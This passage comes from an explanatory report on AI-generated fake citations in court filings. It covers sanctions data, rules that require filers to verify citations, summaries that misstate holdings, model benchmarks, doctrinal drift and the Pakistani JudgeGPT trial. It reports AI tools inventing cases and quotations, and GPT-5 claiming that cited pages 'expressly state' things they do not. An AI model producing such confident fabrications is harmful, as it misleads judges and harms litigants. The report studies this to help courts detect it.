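The first widely publicised case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a federal court in Manhattan. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered them to produce the opinions, they filed texts that ChatGPT had also written and kept defending the cases. In June 2023 Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes his finding of bad faith, based on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court".

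Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The ruling also lists the harms of citing fake opinions: the other side pays to expose them, the client may lose the benefit of real arguments, and a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt that it is real. Hicks notes that appeal courts now quote Castel's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

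Two years later in California, Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was serving as a special master, a person whom a court appoints to handle part of a case. He found the authorities in the plaintiff's brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked them up to learn more, but they didn't exist. Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025) reports that the plaintiff's law firms had to pay $31,100 and that Wilner called it "scary" that the cases had almost gone into an order. He discovered the problem because he tried to read the cases, which a judge who already has a summary of them has less reason to do.

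In Georgia, invented cases did get into a court order. Nimat Shahid had moved to Texas after separating from her husband. He filed for divorce in April 2022, served her by publication instead of having the papers delivered, and obtained a final judgment that July. In October 2023, Shahid asked the trial court to reopen the divorce case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The trial court refused to reopen the divorce case in an order that relied on two of the seven.

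In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) writes for the Georgia Court of Appeals that the order "purports to have been prepared by" Lynch. American trial judges often ask the winning lawyer to draft the order and then sign it, so the false cases may have passed from a filing into a ruling that no one at the court wrote. The appeal court made no finding about "who (or what)" had inserted the false cases, and said it could only speculate that AI had written Lynch's later brief.

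Shahid pointed out on appeal that the two cases were fake. Lynch ignored this in the appeal brief and cited 15 cases, of which seven appeared not to exist and four were real but irrelevant. Lynch used one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay the husband's legal fees for the appeal, though the Georgia courts had ruled out such awards more than 30 years earlier. The court imposed the maximum penalty of $2,500, payable to Shahid.

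The fake cases also changed the outcome of the appeal. There was no transcript of the trial court's hearing, and a Georgia appeal court normally presumes in that situation that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the two non-existent cases rebutted the presumption. Although looking up the two cases before signing the order would have taken about four minutes, the court had to vacate the order and require a new hearing, 20 months after Shahid's petition.

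### When the invented case supports a correct point

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, has had to admit twice in 2026 that it relied on cases that don't exist. The first admission came in extradition appeals by two people wanted in Romania. According to the National Archives' copy of *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, the CPS filed a document in June 2025 that cited *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. The CPS used them to argue that judges still followed *Pilecki*, an earlier ruling on how long a sentence must be to allow extradition.

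A barrister for the Romanian authorities repeated both citations in a second document nine days later, and nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to let the appeals proceed. In February 2026 the barristers left both cases out of their main written argument without explaining why. The appellants' lawyers searched for the cases, found nothing and raised the matter the next day.

The CPS said that AI was the likely source of the error but that the critical failure was that its own lawyer hadn't checked the document properly. It reviewed 78 of that lawyer's other cases and found nothing similar. If the review would have caught any repetition, the rule of three puts the rate in that lawyer's work below about 4%. The CPS also told the court that its barristers hadn't spotted the error, and the judge included this in the draft judgment. In fact, a junior barrister had raised the matter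 independently. The judge corrected the account and accepted the CPS's apology.

*R (LYC) v DPP* concerned a decision to keep prosecuting a boy who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence. The prosecutor's written record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 authority called *R v J*. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes the High Court's statement that both sides agreed the case "does not exist". The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision. The judges found this explanation unsatisfactory but held that the error didn't affect the outcome, because the legal principles in the record were not wrong. They did not establish how *R v J* got into the record, so AI may not have been involved.

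In both English cases, the false authority supported a point that was valid without it. For example, the High Court found that *Pilecki* was still binding. A judge who discovers an invented case should therefore check whether any real ruling supports the same point, and the filer must do the same. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law in place. Vaquill reports that the court refused to treat this as a correction and called it a cover-up.

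### Who files false authorities

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in filings. It held 129 cases from 12 countries in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* gives the total as 2,203, with 1,264 dating from 2026, more than from all earlier years together. In 933 cases (42%), someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support.

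Most of the filers have no lawyer. Vaquill analysed the 1,492 American entries on 12 October 2026 and found 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of 100 entries to litigants in person and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. It includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones.

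Only 117 of the 587 entries for American lawyers name the AI tool. About half of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis. A court that distrusted only briefs written with ChatGPT would miss some false authorities.

These counts can't show how common false citations are, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. They also don't show that people without lawyers are more careless. Comparing the groups would require knowing how many filings each makes, and judges may look harder at filings from people without lawyers. Charlotin says the database does not cover all fake citations. It includes only those a court has discussed in a decision, so it omits any that nobody noticed. The count therefore misses the most serious outcome, in which a judge adopts an invented ruling and no one finds out.

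### What sanctions courts impose

Courts have responded with anything from a warning to suspension from practice. In the cases in the table, all from Vaquill's account, the response depended heavily on what the lawyers did after the error came to light.

| Case | Sanction | What counted against the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York (2023) | $5,000 | They stood by the invented cases |
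| *People v. Crabill*, Colorado (2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served | The lawyer found the problem before the hearing, kept quiet and later blamed an intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon (2025–26) | $110,204, the largest sum in the American data | They removed the cases but kept the claims |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, Fifth Circuit (2026) | $2,500 | The lawyer was slow to accept responsibility |
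| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit (2026) | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court | They filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI or apologising |

Most lawyers in the database faced milder consequences. Of the 587 American entries, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, the median being $3,000. Some of the others record only a warning or an order to explain.

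Courts can also strike out a filing or dismiss a claim, but this punishes a client who may have known nothing about the citations. Even a sanction aimed at the lawyer can disrupt the client's case. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a brief containing police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. New Mexico's Supreme Court fined the lawyer $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. His client, who is serving a life sentence, now has a public defender. Professional discipline isn't available against people who represent themselves, and many of them couldn't pay a large fine.

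### Whether sanctions deter

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he was naive to expect the publicity around the first ChatGPT case to "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. At that pace, 2026 will end with about 460, more than twice the 2025 figure.

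Sanctions haven't stopped the problem, but they may have slowed it, because AI use has grown as well. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers in general had followed the same path and each user erred as often as before, entries would have risen by about 20%, far less than the actual increase. But the survey doesn't measure how much each person uses AI, and someone who tried it occasionally in 2025 may now draft every brief with it. Judges and opponents are also looking harder for false citations, and people probably report more of them to a well-known database. The number of entries could therefore double while the error rate per AI-written brief falls.

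Fines alone are probably a weak deterrent. If an unchecked brief had a one in 50 chance of leading to a $3,000 penalty, the expected cost would be $60. Checking 30 citations takes an hour, which costs most American law firms more than that. Suspension or a humiliating headline is a stronger threat, but only to people who know about the risk. Three years after *Mata*, the New Mexico lawyer said he hadn't understood how prone AI was to inventing facts. Someone who goes to court once, without a lawyer, is even less likely to have heard of these cases.

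A fair test of whether sanctions reduce citation errors would take a random sample of filings from each month, check every citation and compare the error rates before and after a well-publicised sanction. It would need briefs from before ChatGPT as a baseline, since lawyers have always made some citation errors. Until someone does this, the case for sanctions rests more on compensating the other side and encouraging lawyers to admit errors promptly. The courts in *Fletcher* and *Lnu* both indicated that candour could have earned a lighter penalty, and an admission before the ruling gives the judge time to leave the false case out.

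### Rules that make filers verify citations

Several American courts and bar bodies have considered requiring filers to confirm their citations in advance. *Commit or Abstain?* describes the proposals in California and Texas, and Vaquill describes the decisions of two federal appeal courts.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to a southern state's court rules. Judging by the docket number, the state is Florida.

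| Place | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate | Proposed by the State Bar |
| Texas | Anyone who signs a filing represents that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed |
| Florida (apparently) | Filings must verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited" | Rule change, 2026 |
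| Fifth Circuit | A certificate about the use of AI | Considered and declined |
| Ninth Circuit | Certification for two years by one sanctioned firm | Ordered in *Lnu v. Blanche* |

California's proposal would amend a rule of professional conduct for lawyers, so it wouldn't apply to people without lawyers, who account for 59% of the American entries. The Texas proposal covers everyone who signs a filing. It also mentions quotations and holdings, which is important because a rule requiring only that a case exist wouldn't address real cases cited for points they don't support. A duty to verify has an advantage over a certificate about AI because it applies whether the false citation came from a chatbot, a colleague's old brief or a bad memory.

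The main objection is that lawyers already have this duty, as Castel held in *Mata*, and that people sign standard declarations without reading them. A new rule might still help by reminding filers of the duty when they sign. It could also simplify sanctions if a court had to find only that the declaration was false, not that the lawyer acted in bad faith. There is no evidence yet that any of these rules reduces false citations.

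Courts could ask for something harder to provide without checking, such as a link from each citation to the ruling in an official or free public database. A filer who had to find the link would discover most invented cases, and a clerk could open each ruling in seconds. Filers would need another way to supply rulings available only in paid databases. An attached copy is weaker proof than a link, since the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies of invented rulings.

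## Checking that the summary states the law correctly

A tool's summary can misstate what the court decided even when a clerk has opened the cited ruling and found the quoted words in it. Someone with legal training has to read the relevant part of the ruling and compare it with the summary. Misrepresented holdings appear in about two in five matters in Charlotin's database. *Commit or Abstain?* notes that the documented cases now include judges' own orders. It also mentions that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

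### How a summary can misstate a real ruling

The examples below use *Marsh v Dole*, the invented ruling that a landlord who locks out a tenant without written notice owes damages. Suppose Dole had argued that a tenant who owes rent isn't entitled to any notice.

| Error | Wrong summary | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | A landlord who changes the locks owes the tenant damages | Look for words that limit the rule, here "without written notice" |
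| Dictum presented as the holding | A landlord may change the locks without notice if the tenant has abandoned the shop | Ask whether the court needed the statement to decide the case. Marsh had not abandoned the shop |
| Party's argument or dissent presented as the court's view | A tenant who owes rent is not entitled to notice | Find out whose view the passage gives, and whether it won |
| Several rulings merged into one | *Marsh v Dole* requires seven days' written notice | Ask for a pinpoint citation for each part. The seven days come from *Osei v Hart* |
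| Overruled case presented as good law | Notice must be in writing | Look up *Marsh* in a citator, which lists *Pell* as overruling it |

Dissents are easy to mistake for the court's view because many databases keep them in the same document as the majority opinion. A dissenting judge discusses the same facts in the same confident style, and a passage from the middle of a dissent may not show who wrote it. When a summary merges rulings, a judge who later learns that *Pell* accepted spoken notice can't tell from the phrase "seven days' written notice" which part of the rule is still good law.

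### A South Dakota holding summarised in two ways

In *Chambers v. Dakotah Charter* (1992), a person from South Dakota fell from the steps of a bus in Missouri and sued the bus company, also from South Dakota. To decide which state's law applied, the Supreme Court of South Dakota adopted a test from the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, an influential statement of American legal principles, and applied South Dakota law.

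| Faithful summary | Subtly wrong summary |
|---|---|
| South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the accident and the parties. They consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them is centred. In *Chambers*, the parties' ties to South Dakota outweighed the place of injury. | South Dakota courts apply the law of the state where both parties live, not the state where the accident happened. In *Chambers*, both parties were from South Dakota, so South Dakota law applied to an accident in Missouri. |

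Both summaries give the right result for *Chambers*, so checking them against the facts of that case won't reveal the error. A better test is to think of a case where the two summaries lead to different results, then check which result the ruling supports.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, describe a suitable case from an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann ran with 61 US federal judges. In one version, a driver from Nebraska has an accident in Kansas that severely injures his friend, also from Nebraska. Her pain, scarring and similar losses come to $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap.

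The Restatement comment that South Dakota's court adopted says only that a shared home state is "likely" to have the most significant relationship. The wrong summary omits "likely", so the friends' shared home state settles the matter and she receives the full amount, which could make a difference of $500,000. A judge given the faithful summary has to weigh all the connections. One judge in the experiment chose Kansas law because the two weren't married or otherwise specially related, and because the car rental, the accident and the medical treatment were all in Kansas.

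Legal scholars also disagree about how firm this rule is. Klerman and Spamann scored the shared home state as the only correct answer, but Posner and Saran think the test leaves room for the other answer. A good summary would make clear to the judge that the point is open to argument.

For most holdings, a reader can check the summary by marking each word that limits the rule, such as "unless", "only" or "likely", and imagining a case whose outcome depends on that word. If applying the summary to that case would give a different result from applying the ruling, the summary has lost an important part of the rule.

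### Whether models notice a faulty summary

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 language models on tasks based on the work of Korean courts. In the summary task, a model read a ruling and a ready-made summary, then answered yes or no to whether the summary was correct. Three Korean attorneys reviewed the answer key. The models didn't write the summaries, so the results indicate how well they would catch errors, but not how often they would make them.

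The models were much better at noticing invented content than missing content. On 55 statements that tested for invention, they were right 86% of the time on average. On 55 that tested for omission, they were right 60% of the time, compared with the 58% they would have scored by always giving the more common answer. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, had an F1 score of 0.93 for invention and 0.53 for omission across all the tasks.

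In one of the rulings, decision 2001Da10113 of 2002, the Korean Supreme Court found a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the mental capacity to understand it. The court rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, accepted a summary that gave the right conclusion but left out the evidence about capacity and the reasons why the lower court was wrong. A judge with a similar case would need that evidence and those reasons to decide whether the ruling applied. Another model accepted a summary claiming that the Supreme Court had upheld the lower court and defined capacity by a fixed IQ threshold. This second failure means little, because the model answered yes to every question in the benchmark.

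The omission scores may understate the models' ability. In the published examples, the models were asked whether the summary was accurate, and a person could reasonably call an incomplete summary accurate. Every summary leaves something out, and how much that matters depends on the judge's case. Also, each set of 55 statements came from only 11 source items, most of the models were small, and they had to answer in one word. The results are still a good reason not to treat a model's approval as proof that a summary is complete.

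The wording of the question matters too. *TriBench-Ko* includes prompts that suggest an answer, for example by asking whether the lower court's ruling isn't more persuasive. The models averaged an F1 score of 0.65 on these prompts. A judge who asks a model to check a summary should therefore avoid hinting at the answer.

A model's explanation for accepting a citation can also be wrong. Verma examined cases in which GPT-5 accepted a citation to the wrong page. In about two-thirds of them, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. One page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 attributed to it a quotation about reading statements in context.

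Verma then told the models to check whether the page contained the quoted words and supported the specific claim. On court opinions, every model found more of the wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points, but false alarms also rose. Claude Opus 4.6 found 52% of the wrong pages, up from 37%, while its false alarms rose only from 4% to 5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 78%, up from 59%, but its false alarms tripled to 36%.

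A safer procedure is to have the tool quote the words that support each part of its summary, then use an ordinary text search to confirm that the quotations appear in the decision. This catches invented quotations, but it can't detect a missing condition because every quotation may be genuine, so the judge or clerk still has to read the paragraphs around the holding.

### When an accurate summary is out of date

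A summary can describe a ruling accurately and still misstate today's law. *NitiBench+* examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. In the administrative courts, 26.2% of decisions cite a provision that the legislature has amended and another 16.4% cite one it has repealed. Many of these changes won't affect the point that the court decided, but a tool that summarises such a decision without checking the current statute may present a repealed rule as current law.

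Models also tend to repeat older law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 questions about Indian contract law. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, answered all 20 questions on basic contract formation and capacity correctly. It got seven of ten right on a 2018 statutory amendment and related rulings, while Perplexity got six and Meta AI five. When the chatbots erred, they often applied the law as it stood before 2018. Ten questions are too few to establish an error rate, but older law has an advantage in training data because lawyers have had decades to write about it.

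Tests of whether models recognise overruled cases have become more realistic. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests, gave models a short excerpt and asked whether it overruled an earlier decision. Zhang and colleagues gave models full US Supreme Court opinions and asked which cases each opinion overruled. They also asked the models to confirm or deny that a named case had been overruled. Every opinion expressly overruled the named case, yet GPT-5 wrongly denied it for 55 of the 236 pairs of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131. Both models were always right when asked the reverse question, whether the older case had overruled the newer one. The dates alone are enough to answer that question, so the perfect scores don't show that the models understood the opinions.

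Later courts can also weaken a precedent without overruling it, by criticising it or limiting it to its facts. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, gave four models the paragraphs in which later American rulings discussed earlier ones, and asked them to sort 239 of these discussions into five categories. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, at 79%, but it missed nine of the 30 precedents that were no longer good law. The overall score doesn't reflect how serious those nine errors are, because it counts missing an overruled case the same as confusing two kinds of criticism.

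Connecting a model to an official record of overruled cases should help, provided the record is complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested this with documents whose publisher keeps an exact list of replacements. Four AI checkers did nearly as well as a simple lookup when the list was correct. When the researchers removed some entries, the checkers found markedly fewer outdated citations for the affected documents than they had found from the texts alone, and they usually didn't mention any conflict between the list and the texts. Labelling the list as unverified or incomplete restored most of the lost performance in three of the four checkers, though it also brought back their false alarms. A tool that consults a citator should therefore tell both the model and the judge which courts and dates the citator covers.

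### How a small error could become doctrine

Suppose a trial judge in South Dakota copies the wrong summary of *Chambers* into a judgment. The correct test would also have selected the law of the parties' shared home state, so the result is right and nobody appeals. The judgment then enters the tool's collection. When another judge asks which state's law applies to an accident, the search finds both *Chambers* and the new judgment. The new judgment may rank higher because it states the rule in one short sentence that resembles the question. The tool repeats that sentence, the second judge adopts it, and the collection now has two judgments that state the wrong rule.

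If rulings keep repeating an error from a summary, a judge may eventually see half a dozen that agree on a rule no appeal court ever adopted. This is doctrinal drift, a gradual change in how a rule is understood that no court has decided to make. Publishing a flawed opinion is enough to start it. By the time an American judge withdrew a flawed opinion in a case involving the drug company CorMedix, others had already cited it. *Changing All the Time* (Norum, 2023) gave an early and broader warning that people could cede control over the development of common law to AI.

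Small errors could add up over repeated restatements. If each restatement has a 95% chance of keeping a condition and is based only on the previous one, the condition has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten restatements.

| Chance of keeping the condition each time | After 5 restatements | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

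These rates are illustrative and were not measured from court rulings. The calculation assumes that nobody goes back to the original. If every judge reads *Chambers* and has a 95% chance of stating it correctly, about 95% of judgments will state it correctly, however many there are. A tool can therefore slow drift by always showing the original holding first and labelling later restatements.

The closest experiments come from outside law. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through a chain of 100 AI agents, all running on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each agent saw only the previous version and had to pass on the important parts. Across 100 runs of the chain, an average of 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived.

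Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number settled at about nine. If it had reached nine by step 20, the average survival rate up to then was about 95% per step, the same as in the illustration. But a constant rate of 95% would have left almost nothing after 100 steps. The levelling off suggests that a text loses its qualifications early and its core then stabilises. Names and the main sum of money tended to last, while hedges, quotations and attributions were more likely to disappear. In a legal summary, that could mean losing words like "likely" and "the landlord argued that". People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the original but remembered fewer facts.

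This probably overstates the loss in court rulings, because the agents had instructions to select what was important, whereas judges often copy a legal test word for word. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) instead had small models repeatedly translate texts from English into another language and back. One article began by reporting that a lorry driver had been fined after his load of slabs wrecked a passing car. In the version produced after ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received the fine, and after 100 rounds a small car was receiving compensation. Translating through French caused much less distortion, and tighter instructions and less random word choice also reduced it. Courts that work in more than one language have a particular reason to check summaries against the original text.

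Researchers have begun to measure how the meanings of legal terms change in real court documents, but not how AI affects those changes. *Coupled Usage-Sense Processes* (2026) traced how 60 legal terms changed in 100,473 American opinions, grouped by decade from 1950 to 2020. It links each change to passages from the opinions, so a lawyer can check the evidence. For "privacy", the method separated uses in tort, constitutional, search and family law. Almost all of this period predates language models, so the results are a useful baseline for measuring AI's effect.

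*Temporal Decay of Co-Citation Predictability* (2026) compared how Ukrainian courts discussed 116 statutory articles in 2012 and 2024. It used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and found an average distance of 0.043 between the two years, which it calls a 4.3% shift in meaning. That figure is hard to interpret because the texts around an article can change when courts hear different disputes or use new standard wording, even if the article's meaning stays the same. It would help to know how far apart two samples from the same year are, for comparison.

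Neither study tests whether judgments omit the conditions of a particular holding. A court could test this by choosing 20 holdings that each have a clear condition, collecting every later restatement and marking whether it includes the condition. It could then compare judgments from before and after the tool was introduced, or from judges with and without access. The districts in the JudgeGPT trial would be a good place for this test because the random assignment already provides a comparison group.

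### Headnotes, memos and ordinary legal change

Judges relied on imperfect summaries long before AI. Publishers print an editor's short summary, called a headnote, above many rulings, and clerks write memos that judges may read instead of the full case. In *United States v. Detroit Timber & Lumber Co.* (1906), one side relied on the headnote to an earlier case. The US Supreme Court replied that a headnote is not the court's work and that this one had misinterpreted the decision. The court's opinions still carry a notice that the summary at the top is not part of the opinion.

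Citator editors make mistakes too. Demir and Canbaz cite two earlier comparisons, which found that commercial citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of the rulings that had treated a precedent negatively. In ten of the 239 discussions that Demir and Canbaz used, an editor had wrongly marked a neutral mention as negative. These examples all came from cases that a citator had already flagged, so they don't give a general error rate.

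A bad headnote is easier to correct than a bad AI summary. Every reader sees the same headnote, so one complaint can lead the publisher to fix it for all later readers. A precedent tool may write a new summary for each question, and correcting one won't necessarily prevent the same error in the next. Courts could get some of the advantage of headnotes by having a lawyer approve fixed summaries of the rulings used most often.

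Another objection is that common law has always developed through restatement. When judges apply an old rule to new facts, they make the rule broader, narrower or more precise. Slaw, a Canadian online legal magazine, has published an argument that the common law grows because different judges reason in different ways. *When Common Law Ages* (2024) treats later rulings that challenge or disrupt precedent as the normal way American case law changes.

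A judge who deliberately narrows a rule normally gives reasons, which the losing party can challenge on appeal. If a summary accidentally omits one of the rule's conditions, the party has no such reasoning to challenge. Some accepted rules probably also began as careless restatements by people, so the added risk from precedent tools is partly one of scale. They could make such accidents more frequent and repeat the same one in many courtrooms. Appeal courts can still restore the original rule, but only if a party notices the change and can afford to appeal.

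### Whether following precedent more strictly is safer

Two experiments suggest that language models would follow precedent more closely than judges do. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o to repeat a study in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The study varied whether an earlier ruling, which was persuasive but not binding, supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The precedent had no measurable effect on the judges' decisions, but they were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed the precedent more often, and sympathy did not affect its decisions, much like those of law students in a related study. When the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the judges.

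GPT-4o couldn't fit all the documents into one request. The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words and the precedents 37,000, so it worked from its own summaries of both. Some newer models that read the full texts did respond to sympathy, and Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle cues. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the experiment, which places those cues in the agreed facts and the parties' briefs. GPT-4o received these in full.

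For *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 eight versions of the Kansas and Nebraska accident case, 25 times each. The versions varied which party was more sympathetic, where the accident happened, and whether the judge sat in South Dakota or in Wyoming, where courts simply apply the law of the place of the accident. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached the expected answer every time. The judges reached it 52% of the time.

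The gap is smaller if South Dakota's test allows more than one answer. The judges followed the law about 77% of the time on average across the four Wyoming versions, where the rule is clear, and about 45% of the time for South Dakota, where some of the answers counted as errors may have been legitimate judgment. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Running one model 200 times measures that model's consistency and doesn't show how 200 different decision-makers would behave.

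GPT-4.1's results show that a model can be consistent and still get the law wrong. It chose the law of the parties' shared home state in every run, so it scored 100% in South Dakota and 0% in Wyoming. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

Applying the law strictly protects people from a judge's likes and dislikes and makes results more predictable. Neither party should win because one is a paramedic and the other a drug dealer, the contrast used in the accident experiment. A trial judge also has no right to ignore binding precedent because it seems unfair. A tool that accurately reports the controlling rule is therefore useful, even when the judge would prefer a different rule.

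A strict model applies a wrong or outdated summary as consistently as a correct one. For example, Klerman and Spamann tested their judges on a Kansas damages cap in 2017 and 2018, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap in 2019. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the original materials in 2025 and asked whether Kansas had a cap, and its answer was always yes. That was correct for the experiment, but in a real case it would have cost the injured woman $500,000. The human judges had been reluctant to apply the cap. Only 31% of them chose Kansas law, although it was the expected answer for 46%. Their reluctance may have been legally wrong in 2018, but a judge who is uneasy about a result has a reason to reread the precedent and check whether it still applies.

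Posner and Saran also argue that judges' willingness to depart from rules can prevent unjust results and help the law develop. That argument is weaker for trial judges bound by a higher court, who can distinguish a precedent or criticise it in their reasons but still have to follow it where it applies. They need an accurate account of how much room the precedent leaves for a different result. For *Chambers*, the summary should state that a shared home state usually decides the matter, that the court didn't make this an absolute rule, and which facts might justify a different answer.

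## Keeping the decision the judge's own

A judge who adopts a tool's answer without weighing the rulings behind it has in effect let the tool decide that point of law. This can happen even when the judge means well and the citations are accurate. Experiments on automation bias help explain how it happens, and the JudgeGPT trial provides the most evidence on how judges use such a tool in practice.

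### Two ways to rely too much

Automation bias takes two forms: errors of commission, where a person accepts a wrong answer despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where a person overlooks something because the machine left it out. In the baker's case, the tool missed *Pell v Strand Estates* and wrongly listed written notice as a requirement. A judge who follows the tool even though the landlord's brief cites *Pell* makes an error of commission. If neither party cites *Pell*, a judge who stops looking because the answer seems complete makes an error of omission.

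The distinction comes from aviation research. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

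Anchoring, the tendency for whatever a person sees first to pull later judgments towards it, probably contributes to both errors. It affects judges too. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, asked 167 US federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Some first had to rule on a meritless claim that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000. A legal rule isn't a number, so the study supports only the general point that a first suggestion can influence a judge who has good reason to ignore it.

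Time pressure makes it harder to recover from a bad first suggestion, and judges in the JudgeGPT trial reported deciding more than 100 cases a month on average. A clerk who is unsure about a case will usually say so, which warns the judge, but a language model can state a wrong rule as confidently as a right one, as GPT-5's explanations in Verma's tests showed.

### Machine advice in legal decisions

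In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested automation bias with simulated criminal cases. Participants judged whether defendants were guilty and received advice that supposedly came from an AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own view. The participants were not judges and their verdicts had no real consequences, so the experiment is better evidence about when to show advice than about how often judges would make mistakes.

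A field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, found much less influence. In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023), Imai, Jiang and colleagues studied 1,891 cases in which a court had to decide on what terms to release someone after an arrest. In about half of them, the judge received a risk score from a fixed formula that estimates whether the person will miss a hearing or commit another offence. The scores had little overall effect on the decisions.

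These results are compatible. A judge who sets bail every day has a view of the risk before looking at the score, but one who asks a precedent tool about an unfamiliar area of law may have no view to compare with the answer. The second judge is closer to the position of the participants in the simulated cases. Neither experiment used a language model or asked anyone to find precedent.

The clearest figures on trained professionals come from medicine. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience reduced the effect a good deal but did not remove it. The effect on judges could be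 smaller, because two lawyers may be arguing against the wrong answer. It could also be larger, because a radiologist sees the image next to the suggestion, while a judge may see a summary instead of the ruling.

### How the JudgeGPT trial worked

Mehmood and colleagues enrolled 1,559 volunteers, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, from 118 districts. They compared three groups: 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and targeted training, 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course. The first group started in three stages.

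| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Training period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, first stage | 487 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT | March–April 2024 |
| Targeted, second stage | 492 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT | September–October 2024 |
| Targeted, third stage | 218 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT | February–April 2025 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February–April 2025 |
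| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February–April 2025 |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with assignments and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with the tool, and learned to check its output against the sources. The control group also took a course, so the trial can separate the effect of the tool from that of attending a judicial academy course.

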